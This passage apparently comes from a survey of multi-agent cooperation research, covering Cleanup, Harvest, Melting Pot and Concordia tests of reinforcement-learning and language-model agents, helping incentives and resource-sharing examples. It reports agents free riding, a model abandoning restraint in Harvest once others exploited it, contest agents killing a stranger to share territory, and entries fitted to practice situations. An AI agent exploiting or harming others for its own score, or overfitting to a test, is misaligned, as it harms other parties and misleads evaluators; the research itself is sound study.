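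Nobody can calculate these payoffs in a complex simulation, so researchers create helpers and non-helpers and measure what they earn. For Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward. For Harvest, they created cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples where few were left. Language models can be prompted instead. In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues told some copies of GPT-6 Luna to care about the group and others to care only about their own score. In Harvest, the selfish copies earned more whatever the others did. In Cleanup, there were no apples unless someone cleaned, so a lone helper did better than an agent in a wholly selfish group, and greed was the only reason not to help.

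Guo and colleagues also measured the total amount of cleaning over five trials on the same map, to distinguish free riding from division of labour. Cleaning became concentrated among fewer agents for nearly every model. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 still cleaned about as much in total and maintained their returns, which suggests division of labour. Total cleaning and returns both fell for teams of GPT-6 Sol, which suggests free riding. These results come from only three runs per game.

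### One selfish newcomer

Replacing one trained agent with a selfish one tests whether the others' helpfulness leaves them open to exploitation. In the turn-taking example, total welfare stays at 4 because the three remaining helpers still meet every need, so the designer has to check the helpers' outcomes separately to see their loss. Running the test both with the helpers' policies frozen and while they keep learning is useful, because helpers that keep learning may stop helping.

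Both responses appeared when Guo and colleagues put Claude Opus 5.5 in a group with four other models. In Cleanup, Claude kept cleaning the river for everyone while two of the others almost stopped. The mixed group collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one, but Claude's own return was far lower than it had been among copies of itself. In Harvest, Claude could not protect the orchard from the other four agents, which stripped it. Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow after noting that "Apples held back mostly go to others".

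The harm selfish agents do also depends on the layout. In SocialJax, a single selfish agent severely reduced the others' returns in the open version of Harvest. When walls divided the apples between two rooms, it took more than one selfish agent to do this, because an agent that had emptied one room had to find its way into the other.

### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

Agents that train together can learn habits that work only with each other. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced Melting Pot, which tests for this. Researchers train a group in one of 21 games, then place its members among agents they did not train with. The trained agents are the majority in resident tests and the minority in visitor tests. A third kind of test fills every place with copies of one trained agent, which exposes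 agents that rely on a different agent to do a particular job.

In the first results, agents trained on the group's reward usually left strangers better off, but on average they scored lower than agents trained on their own reward. In some games they had met only cooperators in training, and selfish strangers exploited them. In Cleanup, though, only agents trained on the group's reward did significantly better than random behaviour, so an agent needs to be able to help others without helping everyone unconditionally.

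*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition. The final round used 51 unseen tests in four games, with 80 episodes per entry, and 8 of the 23 teams beat the best earlier method. The winning entry used hand-written rules for each game and no learning. In Cleanup, according to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, its agents lined up along a wall to recognise each other, then sent the two nearest the water to clean.

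The contest ranked entries only by what their own agents earned, and high-ranking entries often left the strangers badly off. In one game about claiming territory, two agents from the same entry killed the only stranger and then shared the land. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have used several measures of welfare. A designer who tests a helping bonus should likewise record what happens to agents outside the trained group.

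The language-model teams that succeeded without helping show that agents can also score well without cooperating. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the contest and found that top entries did better mainly in tests that did not particularly require cooperation. Some lower-ranked entries seemed better at following conventions and returning favours. The estimates of these abilities are rough because few tests called for some of them.

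Language models had similar trouble with strangers in the next contest. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 0.43 out of 1 on unseen negotiations, strikes and other social situations. Only five entries clearly beat a simple "rational" agent. Several participants reported much higher scores on the practice situations, which suggests they had fitted their agents to those situations. All the entries ran on Gemma 2, a small and now outdated model, so the average score is weak evidence about current models, and the gap between practice and test scores is the more useful result.

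### Changing the network, the supply and the cost

A design may also fail when its surroundings change. The bonus for filling shortfalls and the weight w seemed interchangeable in the original network, but they produce different results if the four-agent group loses the link between B and D. B's four spare units can then reach D only through A. Each unit still adds 3 to group welfare once it reaches D, so without a cap the group could reach 151. The bonus gives B nothing for sending units to A, because A is not short. If the bonus is the only incentive, B keeps its units and welfare stops at 139. With w = 0.5, B gains 0.5 from each unit that A passes on to D, provided B's training looks far enough ahead to count D's gain.

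Scarcity can change which simple rule is best. Suppose the original group has only six units, with 2 at A, 3 at B, 1 at C and none at D.

| Rule, with six units | Sending costs 1 | Sending costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never transfer | 119 | 119 |
| Send in proportion to need | 121 | 115 |
| Send only spare units | 123 | 121 |

The proportional rule now takes units from agents that need them. Each such transfer saves the recipient 6, but the sender loses 6 plus the penalty for sending. When that penalty is 3, the rule that was best with 12 units is worse than doing nothing.

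The length of the test can also matter. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that resetting the world after every episode removes the pressures that produce social structure, and recommends games where reputations persist. In OpenSocialJax, where the language models kept notes from one trial to the next, several teams earned the most in the second trial and less after that, so a two-trial test would have missed the decline.
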